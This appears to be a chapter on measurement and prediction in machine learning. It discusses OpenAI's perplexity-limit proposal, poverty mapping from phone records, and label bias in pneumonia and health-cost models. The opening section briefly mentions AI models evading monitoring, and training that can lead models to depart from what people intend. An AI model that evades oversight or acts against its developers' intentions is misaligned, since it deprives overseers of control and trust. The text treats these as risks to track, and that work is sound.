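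Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the average loss is 0.77 and the perplexity is about 2.15, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing at random between two tokens each time.

Pachocki argued that compressing text and predicting it are equivalent, and that surprising new abilities mainly come from better compression. He expected further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until people have reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a report for The Next Web, quotes them calling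 perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". She notes that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

Loss is a good measure of how well a pretrained model predicts a given text, but it is harder to compare between laboratories because they divide text into tokens differently, and loss is the average penalty per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total penalty of 18. If one splits the sentence into 20 tokens, its loss is 0.90, and if the other splits it into 25, its loss is 0.72. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put its models closer to any limit. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover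 (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could easily put together a shared set of texts.

Inferring capability from loss is the weak step. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply of 4 December, calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

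| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. o3 could solve so many problems that GPT-4o couldn't that doubts about what the capability score measures do little to defend loss as a measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the same pattern over a longer period, with OpenAI's loss changing little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 although the models improved greatly. Pachocki had anticipated part of this, since his own list of problems included advances outside pretraining, according to Larsen and colleagues.

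Kaplan also objects that if loss became a limit, a company could change its training at almost no cost so that the loss looked worse while the model was no weaker, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives probability zero to every token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, because −ln(p) grows without limit as p approaches zero. The model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, or disagree about whether something was a trick. Kaplan's other objection is that companies could obey the limit but put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

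So loss might be valid for research but much less so as a limit, just as the PHQ-9 might be valid for a doctor's consultation but much less so for awarding benefits. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on perplexity under a reasonable third party, because they want AI development to slow down and think the standard could be improved later. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together these would make a table of indicators of the kind Bradburn and colleagues describe. The usual drawback of such a table is that a model could be over the limit on one indicator and under it on another, so the companies would have to agree in advance on what to do in that case.

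## Is a model's output a prediction of a label or a measurement of a property?

Economists, doctors and courts often use AI models to find out about households, patients and defendants. Computer scientists call nearly every output of such a model a prediction, even when it concerns the present. In 2022 the philosopher Alexander Mussgnug argued that this habit is harmful because people who set out to predict a recorded value check their work differently from people who set out to measure a property. His main example is poverty.

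### Estimating wealth from phone records

A national household survey typically costs more than $1 million and takes 12 to 18 months, so governments of poor countries often rely on old figures. Angola held no census between 1970 and 2014. *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On, 2015) describes a trial of a cheaper method in Rwanda. The researchers obtained anonymised records of billions of calls, texts and other interactions from the country's largest phone network. They also surveyed 856 randomly chosen subscribers by phone, which cost $12,000 and took four weeks, and linked each person's answers to their phone records.

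The label was a wealth index made from eight answers: whether the household had electricity, a refrigerator, a radio, a television, a bicycle or a motor scooter, how many people lived in it, and how many children there were. The researchers combined the answers by taking their first principal component, which is the weighted sum that varies most from person to person when the squares of the weights must add up to one. If there were only two items, televisions and refrigerators, on the same scale and with a correlation of 0.6, they would get equal weights, and the sum would carry 80% of their variation. A third item that had no correlation with either would get a weight of zero, however much it mattered to a family. The weights are calculated from how the answers vary together, without any separate measure of poverty.

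A program turned each subscriber's records into several thousand numbers describing, for example, when and how much the person called, how their contacts were connected and where they travelled. The elastic net, a fitting method that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero, then used these numbers as inputs to produce a formula for the index. For people whose answers were not used in the fitting, the formula's outputs had a correlation of 0.68 with the index.

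The researchers then applied the formula to 1.5 million other subscribers and averaged the outputs by district. Across Rwanda's 30 districts, these averages correlated at about 0.92 with wealth in a government survey of 12,792 households. Averages over thousands of people are more accurate than individual outputs because random errors partly cancel. The method produces an estimate for each of 2,148 much smaller areas, but Blumenstock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check those directly because no other data were detailed enough.

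### From measuring poverty to predicting a survey

The economists originally wanted to know about people, specifically how poor the households in a district are now. Supervised learning requires labels, so developers work on a question about data instead, asking what index value a survey team would have recorded there. Mussgnug calls this change "predictive reframing". "Prediction" describes the output fairly during training and testing, because the program produces a number before comparing it with the recorded one. When people use the model, there is usually no recorded value to predict; almost none of the 1.5 million subscribers, for example, will ever take the survey.

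Someone who claims to measure poverty has to defend the index, because a bicycle may be a sign of wealth in a village and of poverty in a city, and economists can argue about whether children should count at all. A developer who claims only to predict the index can take it as given and report a correlation. Mussgnug points out that the Rwanda study lists the eight questions only in its supplementary materials, and that the researchers did not validate the index. They could reply that others had already done that work, since they cited an influential 2001 article by Deon Filmer and Lant Pritchett defending asset indices.

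That reply suggests a division of labour, in which computer scientists check that the model reproduces the index and economists check that the index reflects poverty. Mussgnug objects that two good links can make a bad chain. Suppose the model's output has a correlation of 0.68 with the index, as in Rwanda, and the index has a correlation of 0.7 with true wealth (an invented figure). If we call these correlations r₁ and r₂, the correlation between the output and true wealth can lie anywhere in the range

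r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Here the range is 0.476 ± 0.524, or about −0.05 to 1. Stronger correlations narrow it. If both were 0.9, it would run from 0.62 to 1.

Near the bottom of the range, the model would have learned the index's faults rather than the wealth the index is meant to measure. For example, whether a household has electricity or a television may partly reflect how close it is to a city, and so may the phone masts that carry its calls. The model's output would then match the index because both reflect distance from the city.

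A model trained to predict a survey index of wealth could track wealth without reproducing the index's faults. For example, the index might class herders as poor because they have no electricity, even though they own many cattle. If their phone records resemble those of prosperous traders elsewhere, the model gives them a high value. A developer who is predicting the index has to count this as an error, although it is an improvement for anyone who wants to measure wealth. Mussgnug concludes that as long as developers judge models only by agreement with a survey index, they can make measurement cheaper but never more accurate than the survey.

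### Errors that depend on wealth

The formula shows only what is possible, but errors related to wealth do occur. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, fitted models that estimate wealth from satellite images in ten countries. The correlation between the estimated and surveyed rankings was 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, but 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas and 0.40 to 0.82 within rural ones. Towns are richer than villages on average, and buildings are easy to see from above, so a model can do fairly well just by telling towns from villages. An aid programme that works only in villages would get less from such a map than its overall accuracy suggests. In Rwanda, too, part of the correlation came from the difference between town and country, although some remained within each.

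On average, the satellite models also put urban wealth too low and rural wealth too high. The researchers suggest that this may be because statistical fitting pulls estimates towards the average. If a formula minimises squared errors and its outputs have a correlation of r with the index, people who are d points from the average on the index get outputs only about r²d points from the average. With r = 0.68, r² is 0.46, so people 20 points below average come out about 9 points below. The poorest therefore look less poor than they are, and anyone who applies a fixed poverty line to the outputs will miss many of the people under it.

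A measuring instrument should also respond when the quantity changes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly used phone-based poverty estimates to choose who received cash. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, 2023) ran a randomised trial within the programme, in which 27,673 people received five monthly payments of about $14 and 21,410 others had to wait. The researchers surveyed 9,511 of these people by phone and found that the payments had improved food security by 0.06 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07. When they estimated these outcomes from phone records instead, the effects differed considerably from the survey's.

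This was a hard test because the effects were small and the programme had selected everyone in the trial for having an estimated income below $1.25 a day, which left little variation for a model to learn from. An instrument that ranks large differences correctly can still miss small ones. The journal version, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2025), reports that the phone-based estimates came close to the survey's once the researchers combined them with outcome data from after the payments. The Togo results show that a model tested on differences between people needs a separate test on changes over time, not that phone records are useless for measuring wealth.

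### Training as calibration

Mussgnug would keep the models but change how people describe them. He proposes that supervised models for tasks like this one are "automatically calibrated model-based measurements". The term "model-based measurement" comes from Boumans, who applied it to cases where economists use a model instead of a physical instrument. "Automatically calibrated" refers to training, which Mussgnug compares step by step with calibration.

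| Calibrating a caliper | Building the Rwandan model |
|---|---|
| Get gauge blocks of known length | Survey 856 people and compute their index values |
| Record the caliper's reading for each block | Collect the same people's phone records |
| Assume a form for the relation, such as a straight line | Choose a type of model |
| Adjust the line until it fits | Train the model |
| Check it with another block | Test it on people left out of the training |
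| Measure a new rod | Estimate the wealth of other subscribers |

He also compares the models to a watch. Someone who sets a watch by an atomic clock uses it to tell the time, not to predict what the atomic clock would show. By the same reasoning, developers calibrate a model against a survey index, but the people who use the model are measuring poverty. The index is then a reference standard, which can be faulty, so developers would have to ask whether they had chosen the right one and how the remaining differences between the model's outputs and the index relate to poverty.

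The definition of the second doesn't mention any particular clock, so metrologists can work out how far a watch departs from it. The poverty index isn't based on a comparable definition, and people who disagree about what poverty is will disagree about which differences are errors. Calling the model's output a measurement of poverty makes this question harder to avoid, as Mussgnug intends, but doesn't answer it.

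Training also differs from calibrating a caliper in the direction of the fit. The machinist fitted readings to known lengths and then worked backwards from a new reading to a length, while training fits the known values directly to the inputs. Suppose the average index is 50, and phone records yield a score that equals the index plus a random error and has a correlation of 0.68 with the index. For a subscriber with a score of 30, the machinist's method would give an index of 30. A trained model would multiply the 20-point gap from the average by 0.46, the square of the correlation, and give 50 − 0.46 × 20 = 40.8, because part of such a low score is probably random error.

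For people like those in the survey, the trained model's outputs will be closer on average. But in a district where the average index is 30, they will average about 40.8, while the machinist's method will be right on average, because her result for a rod doesn't depend on how long most rods are. Meteorologists also combine readings with prior expectations when they estimate the temperature at a point out at sea, so this doesn't disqualify the model. But they can state the forecast and the reading separately, whereas a trained formula combines the evidence about a person with an assumption about that person's population.

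### What Tal claims

Tal, whose account of calibration Mussgnug relies on, makes the weaker claim, in a 2023 paper on healthcare, that measurement and supervised learning have similar structures of inference. Both evaluate a variable from some concrete input. In both, people first use reliable data to model a stable association between inputs and outputs, and later extend that association to new cases. They also adjust the model to make its estimates more accurate, and present the results to decision makers as evidence that is trustworthy within limits.

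Tal then warns against overstating these similarities. A learned model is a computation rather than a material instrument, and its input is a representation of an object or event rather than the object or event itself. It is also a model of data, not of the process of measuring. Tal mentions many other differences of method and institution but doesn't list them. He concludes that there is "a reasonable hope" of drawing useful lessons from metrology, but doesn't say that the outputs of learned models are measurements.

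The least important of these differences is that a model's output is computed, because the official definition of measurement allows for calculation and every digital thermometer uses a chip to calculate its reading.

Whether the input is an object or a representation depends partly on what counts as part of the instrument. If the camera is included, an instrument that examines photographs of moles takes the patient's skin as its input. But working from a representation makes it harder to go back and check the object. A machinist who suspects that her grip affected a reading can loosen it and measure again, but an economist with last year's phone records can't tell from them whether two sisters were sharing a phone.

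The most serious difference seems to be the lack of a model of the process. If the phone company halves the price of night calls, people will call more at night, and the trained formula's outputs may change even though nobody's wealth has. An economist who had modelled how income and prices affect calling could correct for the new price. The trained formula contains only the association between night calls and the index at the time of the survey. The machinist's equation for her caliper was a black box too, but she knew that the length of the rod sets the distance between the jaws, and she could name other things that affect the reading, such as heat.

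### Instruments that learn

In *AI in Science*, Indrė Žliobaitė (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, assumes that scientists use learned models as measuring instruments and asks what this changes. Žliobaitė says a traditional instrument has a fixed function, which its makers specified in advance on physical grounds and calibrated. Scientists then drew inferences from its readings. With a learned instrument, the training data, the type of model and the penalty for errors become part of the measuring procedure, so some of the inference takes place inside the instrument, before any scientist sees a result.

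Some familiar checks are weaker when an instrument relies on a learned model. Calibration may establish how the instrument behaves only on data like those its makers used. Failed replications are harder to interpret, because two laboratories with nominally the same system may have versions trained on different data. Highlighting the parts of an image that affected an output doesn't establish that the output is a valid measurement. Žliobaitė's *What Do Learned Models Measure?* describes two thermometers with learned software that both pass the standard tests but disagree by an amount that varies with the temperature.

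On the model-based account, Žliobaitė's contrast with traditional instruments is too sharp. The person who read 21.3 on her living-room thermometer also needed assumptions, about sunlight and settling time, to reach a claim about the room. Žliobaitė partly grants this when she writes that learned instruments move familiar kinds of uncertainty to a new place and don't create new kinds. The bigger change is in who knows the assumptions. Computer scientists often build and test programs for medical images, while doctors mainly supply labels and help with evaluation. Hospitals that later adopt a program may have no access to its training data and know little about when it fails.

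The problem is worse when nobody can check the labels independently. *Success Without Measure* (Devereaux, 2026) discusses methods that turn old texts into measurements of past psychological attributes. As an invented example, suppose a program scores eighteenth-century letters for anxiety by counting words such as "dread", and its makers confirm that readers find the high-scoring letters more anxious. The readers respond to the same words, so the program would pass this test even if the letter writers used "dread" only because it was fashionable.

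Devereaux calls this "endogenous validation", because the operations that make the texts scoreable also limit the evidence for judging the scores. She argues that a strong claim to measurement requires credible conditions under which the assumed link between attribute and text could fail. The phone-based estimates can meet that requirement, since a surveyor can visit a household and count its possessions. Someone who died in 1790 can't answer a questionnaire, although a doctor's notes might sometimes provide a separate check.

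Early thermometer makers also lacked independent values to compare their readings with. Philosophers, including Jensen and Stoll (2026) in *Coordinating Machine Learning Models for Measurement*, have begun to discuss coordination for learned models.

### Wealth, arrests and tumours

How well the word "measurement" fits a model's output depends on what the output is about. It helps to ask whether there is a measurand (a quantity intended to be measured), whether the procedure has any contact with the object, and whether anyone has modeled how the object produced the input.

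A household's wealth can be a clear measurand, such as the market value of everything it owns, minus its debts, on a given day. The Rwandan index is different, with no unit and an arbitrary zero. But metrologists accept quantities that a procedure defines, such as Rockwell hardness, so the measurand could be the index itself, meaning the number that this survey, with these weights, would give for this household. Predicting the index would then be the same as measuring it indirectly. Engineers do something similar when they convert the result of one hardness test into a value for another, using a table that holds only for similar metals. Whether the index reflects poverty would still be an open question about validity.

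The method has contact with subscribers because the records come from their own calls. A household without a phone leaves no records, so the method gives no value for it. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, describes a study of aid targeting in Afghanistan that ran into this problem, and warns that such systems may miss the most marginalised people. In Rwanda, the correlation across districts was almost the same whether or not the government's figures included households without phones. That is reassuring about district averages, but the method still gives no value for a poor family that the records leave out. Economists have a rough idea of the process, which is that richer people can afford more calls and more travel. This explains why phone use is associated with wealth, but not how strong the association should be or when it will change.

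A court may use a score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again within two years. When the program computes the score, the arrest hasn't happened and may never happen, so it can't have affected the program's inputs. A barometer, by contrast, measures the present air pressure, which a forecaster uses to predict tomorrow's storm. If no storm comes, the forecast was wrong even though the barometer was right. Parker and others applied the same condition to weather reconstructions, which count as measurements only of states that the atmosphere was actually in.

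The score is better described as a prediction than as a measurement of a defendant's present tendency to reoffend. Physicists can measure a radioactive atom's tendency to decay by counting decays in a large sample, because their theory implies that all atoms of an isotope are alike, but no theory implies that two 25-year-olds with three convictions each are alike. Whether someone is arrested also depends on where the police patrol and whether the person finds work, so the tendency wouldn't belong to the defendant alone. At the level of a group, the score might also be a reasonable estimate of how often people with similar records were arrested in the past.

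A program that classifies a mole as malignant or benign is closer to measurement in most respects. The mole is already malignant or benign when it is photographed, and light from the mole formed the image. Pathologists assigned the training labels after examining tissue from similar moles. Doctors also partly understand how malignancy affects a mole's appearance, since malignant moles tend to have irregular borders and uneven colours, although nobody wrote this into the program.

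But the program treats malignancy as a kind, not an amount, so JCGM's definition of measurement excludes it. Clinical chemists use a separate term, "examination", for finding out which kind something belongs to. Uncertainty also has to be expressed differently, because "malignant ± 0.5" means nothing. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* proposes giving a probability for each class instead. An output of 0.8 would then express how sure one should be that the mole is malignant, not how malignant it is.

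Stevens defined measurement broadly and would have called the classification a nominal measurement. The choice of word matters little, since a classifier needs validation either way. Pathologists also record a melanoma's depth in millimetres. If developers trained a program on the same photographs with depth as the label, its output would have a unit and an ordinary measurand.

### The case for keeping "prediction"

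Statisticians use "prediction" for an estimate of any value they haven't observed, whether past, present or future. Earth scientists, for example, have used machine learning to "predict" rainfall in the age of the dinosaurs. Specialists are unlikely to misunderstand the word, and it implies no more than the usual tests can show, that the outputs agree with labels to a certain degree. Calling the outputs "measurements" could lead people to trust a model more than those tests justify. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock already worry that policymakers may mistake satellite-based maps for objective measures of poverty.

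Calling a model's output a measurement also probably wouldn't make developers more careful. Psychologists have called their tests measurements for about a century, yet the complaints of Michell and of Alexandrova and Haybron suggest that using the word hasn't led many of them to examine their concepts. It may not lead computer scientists to do so either, since they have less training in the subject matter.

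Mussgnug can answer that the modest meaning of "prediction" rarely reaches the public. Researchers say they predict poverty when their models predict an index of household assets such as refrigerators and radios, and developers who want funding have little reason to stress the difference. The complaint is fair, but it is mainly about the word "poverty". The title "Predicting an asset index from phone records" would avoid this confusion. An aid agency that wanted to use the paper's map would know that it still had to check how well the index reflects poverty, and whether the model's errors are larger for the people the agency most wants to reach.

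## What if the labels differ from what decision makers want to know?

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. The plan was to predict each patient's probability of dying and admit those at high risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one set of records the most accurate model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the weighted-sum formula from the sepsis example. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

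Another program, less accurate but easier to read, produced its results as rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the doctors the researchers asked thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Rich Caruana, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

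Nobody could read rules off the neural network, but the researchers assumed that it had picked up the same pattern. They could have repaired it for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else in it needed repair. For example, it might have given pregnant women low risk scores if doctors had treated them aggressively too. So the researchers used logistic regression instead. It also made asthma look protective, but someone could fix that by changing one weight. Their caution seems to have been justified, because when Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable model to 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 had died, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

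### Matching the labels

There is no reason to think anyone miscounted the deaths. Tal uses the case to criticise what he calls the label-matching conception of accuracy, under which a model is accurate to the extent that its outputs match the labels in a reliable and representative dataset. This conception is attractive because it is simple to apply, since a developer can count matches without knowing any medicine.

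In an invented example, a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients a year.

| | Patients | Care they get | Deaths | Deaths if they all got ordinary care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 100 | Intensive | 5 | 20 |
| No asthma | 900 | Ordinary | 90 | 90 |

A model whose only input is whether a patient has asthma will fit these labels best by scoring asthmatics 0.05 and everyone else 0.10, which are the recorded death rates. But if the hospital starts admitting the patients with the higher scores and treating the others at home with ordinary care, 20 of every 100 asthmatics will die instead of 5.

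Testing the model on more of the hospital's labels would make matters worse, because the wrong ranking scores better on them. The model's AUC is about 0.53. A model that gave asthmatics a risk of 0.20 and everyone else 0.10, the correct risks under ordinary care, would have an AUC of about 0.47 and score worse than guessing. Even a program that correctly identified all 95 people who died would flag only five asthmatics.

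Tal argues that the doctors wanted to know who would die if all patients received the same care, but the labels recorded who died under the care each patient actually received. A patient's features affect the outcome both directly and through the treatment that doctors choose because of those features. A model that accurately predicts actual outcomes has to combine both effects, but a doctor who is about to choose a treatment needs to know the direct effect alone.

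Diagnosis has the same problem. In the United States, Black patients with skin cancer are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so early cancers in Black patients may be scarce in biopsy records even if every biopsy result is correct. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy wants to know what a timely biopsy would find, not how likely someone is to order one.

Tal distinguishes labels from the target variable, which is what users want to know. Even ideal labels are operationalisations, observable stand-ins for something nobody can observe directly. Metrologists are used to this gap, and allow for a caesium fountain's own estimated error when they calibrate other clocks against it. One could object that supervised learning was never meant to answer questions about what would have happened, and that a model which fits the real world is accurate by any ordinary standard, but Tal replies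 that this confuses labels with the target variable.

### From the question to the spreadsheet

Tal describes a chain from the target variable to the recorded data, with a different error at each link. The examples below apply it to pneumonia.

| Stage | For pneumonia | Error that enters here |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Whether the patient would die if all patients got the same care | |
| Intended label | Whether the patient in fact died | Target specification bias: patients got different care |
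| Actual label | Whether the hospital knows of a death | Label bias: a patient who died after going home counts as a survivor |
| Recorded data | A 1 or a 0 in a file | Data acquisition error: a clerk types 0 for a patient who died |

A long chain can work when people know how its steps are related, as they do for a kitchen scale, which is many steps away from the constants that define the kilogram. Developers of medical models have worked hard on the last two errors in the table, for example by cleaning up labels, but that work would leave the asthmatics' scores at 0.05.

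Collecting more records from the same hospital wouldn't help either. Going from 100 asthmatics to 10,000 would cut the standard error of their death rate from about 2.2 percentage points to 0.22, but the estimate would stay near 5%, because the hospital keeps sending asthmatics to intensive care. Target specification bias is a systematic error, like the living-room thermometer's extra 0.3 degrees. A standard statistical fairness test might miss it too, because the scores match the recorded death rates in both groups. Records from a hospital that treats asthmatics like everyone else could reveal it.

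However, existing records sometimes contain traces of treatment. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* looks for them in a 1989 database of pneumonia patients. Untreated risk probably rises smoothly with blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. In the records, the risk of death jumps at some levels and falls at others, which suggests that doctors treat patients differently on either side of a threshold. This is compatible with Tal's argument, because the jumps look suspicious only to someone who already has a view about how the untreated disease behaves. The asthma rule was noticed in the same way. For this reason, Tal recommends readable models as a source of hypotheses that people with medical knowledge can test.

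### When the label is the wrong kind of thing

In the pneumonia case, the label and the target are both deaths, but a proxy label records a different kind of property from the target. The best-known example is using health costs to represent illness. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program used a patient's insurance claims from one year, without information on race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the next. At the hospital they studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the extra help.

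The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and health. The program predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest that poverty makes it harder to get care, and that distrust and discrimination also play a part. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

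Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way but with different labels. They found the following for the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
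| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. With the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores by 84%.

Better labels can largely fix a bad proxy, though a count of chronic conditions may still understate illness among people who rarely see a doctor, because conditions get into the records only when a doctor diagnoses them. According to Tal, better labels can't completely fix target specification bias, which remains even when the label and the target are the same kind of property. The hospital wanted to know who would benefit most from extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the neediest patients will. Suppose intensive care lowers the risk of death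 from 20% to 5% for asthmatics with pneumonia and from 60% to 57% for patients with advanced cancer. The cancer patients are in greater danger, but the reduction in risk is five times as large for the asthmatics. A label that records only how ill people became can't show this difference.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) includes the cost example in a wider argument that many harms blamed on biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct, such as the need for care, and its operationalisation. It recommends that developers borrow social scientists' checks for validity. Obermeyer and colleagues carried out one of these checks when they tested whether patients with equal predicted costs were equally healthy. Health was not part of the label, so an ordinary test on held-out records would have compared predicted costs only with actual costs.

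Comparing a program's scores with those of similar programs can also mislead. COMPAS, which American courts use to assess defendants, counts someone as reoffending if police arrest them again within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models that judge other models' answers.

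One of Jacobs and Wallach's examples involves no obvious proxy. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid in a rolling one-month period. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The system could record every payment correctly and still miscalculate the monthly wage. Jacobs and Wallach think the developers might have noticed the problem if they had checked whether the result depended on the day the period began.

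### Can a correction make a model both fairer and more accurate?

Computer scientists often say that fairness reduces accuracy, because adjusting a model to treat groups more fairly usually worsens its fit to the labels. Tal argues that this reasoning depends on the label-matching conception. Raising the asthmatics' scores from 0.05 to 0.20 worsens the fit to the labels, but it gives doctors a better answer to their question, and beds go to the people in most danger.

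The results from Obermeyer and colleagues support him. A model trained to predict chronic conditions instead of costs is worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, so whether the fairer model is less accurate depends on which patients the hospital wants to find.

The claim doesn't extend to every correction, though. Suppose that 15% of patients from a remote district die when treated at home, because nurses rarely reach them, compared with 12% of city patients. If home care were equally good everywhere, only 10% of the remote patients would die. A hospital that ranked people by their risk under equal care would give beds to city patients first and send the remote patients home to care that is still poor. This decision should depend on what would happen to each patient at home as things are now. Tal allows for this, since he says that decision makers have to judge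 which conditions to equalise, and for whom. But predicting risk as if an injustice didn't exist can make the score less useful and the decision unfair.

There is also a risk of removing the conflict by definition. Tal writes that when people build a fairness criterion into the target, it becomes part of the benchmark for accuracy. This is harmless in the asthma case, because what would happen to asthmatics under ordinary care is a question of fact. But if men with pneumonia die more often than women under the same care, and a hospital admits equal shares of both, it will send home some men who are in more danger than some of the women it admits. There may be good reasons for the rule, but calling the result more accurate would hide the added danger to those men. Jacobs and Wallach similarly think that many disputes over the mathematics of fairness definitions are really about values, and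 that people should argue about them openly as such. Tal would probably agree, since he had already described his concept of accuracy as "value-laden" in the abstract of a talk, *Responsible measurement and the ethics of big data* (Tal, 2021).

### Estimating what didn't happen

The right number is harder to find because records contain only the outcome of the care each patient received. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) use the term "target variable bias" for both this problem and faulty proxies, and note that the two can interact.

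*Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) sets out the standard conditions for working out from such records what would have happened under a different treatment:

- The treatments are well defined, and a patient's recorded outcome is the one that the treatment they received would produce.
- Every type of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment.
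- Among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment was unrelated to how they would fare under either one.

The invented hospital fails the second condition because it sent every asthmatic to intensive care, so its records don't support a figure of 20% over one of 12% or 30%.

Suppose instead that its doctors had treated some asthmatics at home. Half of all asthmatics arrive with mild pneumonia, which kills 8% of them under ordinary care, and half arrive with severe pneumonia, which kills 32%, so the average is 20%. The doctors sent home mostly mild cases, in a ratio of nine to one. The death rate at home was therefore

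0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 32% = 10.4%

If the records include severity, an analyst can calculate the two rates separately and average them with equal weight, which gives the correct 20%. If the doctors judged severity at the bedside and never wrote it down, the third condition fails. The analyst sees only the 10.4% and can't tell from the records that it is too low.

Averaging in this way is a simple form of G-computation. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends this and related methods for intensive care, preferably with data from randomised trials. The paper also describes how predictions can change the outcomes that later models learn from. If a hospital acted on the corrected scores, sent its asthmatics to intensive care and then trained a new model on the results, asthma would look protective again. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual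 scenario*, a study of prostate cancer, concludes that progression without treatment can be estimated, but only with additional causal assumptions that nobody can test.

Tal's comparison with clocks is weakest here. Physicists can run a caesium fountain at two densities to work out its frequency at zero density, but doctors can't withhold intensive care from half their patients with asthma to measure the risk of death without it. Tal accepts that this would be wrong, and suggests combining causal methods with clinical judgement. He also wants developers to report accuracy relative to the counterfactual target, with a margin for uncertainty, but admits that methods for doing so are at an early stage. Developers would have to use judgement to set much of that margin, so two careful teams could report quite different margins.

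Researchers have several ways to get closer to what decision makers want to know. One is to find patients who all received the same care. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) examines models that use records from before a new treatment existed to predict how patients would have fared without it. Comparing these predictions with the outcomes of people who got the treatment can give an unbiased estimate of its effect, provided that the model predicts well for the relevant groups. If other care has also improved since then, the comparison will make the treatment look better than it is. Another way is to ask about smaller changes in treatment. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) offers a method for predicting outcomes under a different pattern of treatment, such as one in which only 10% of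 people have access.

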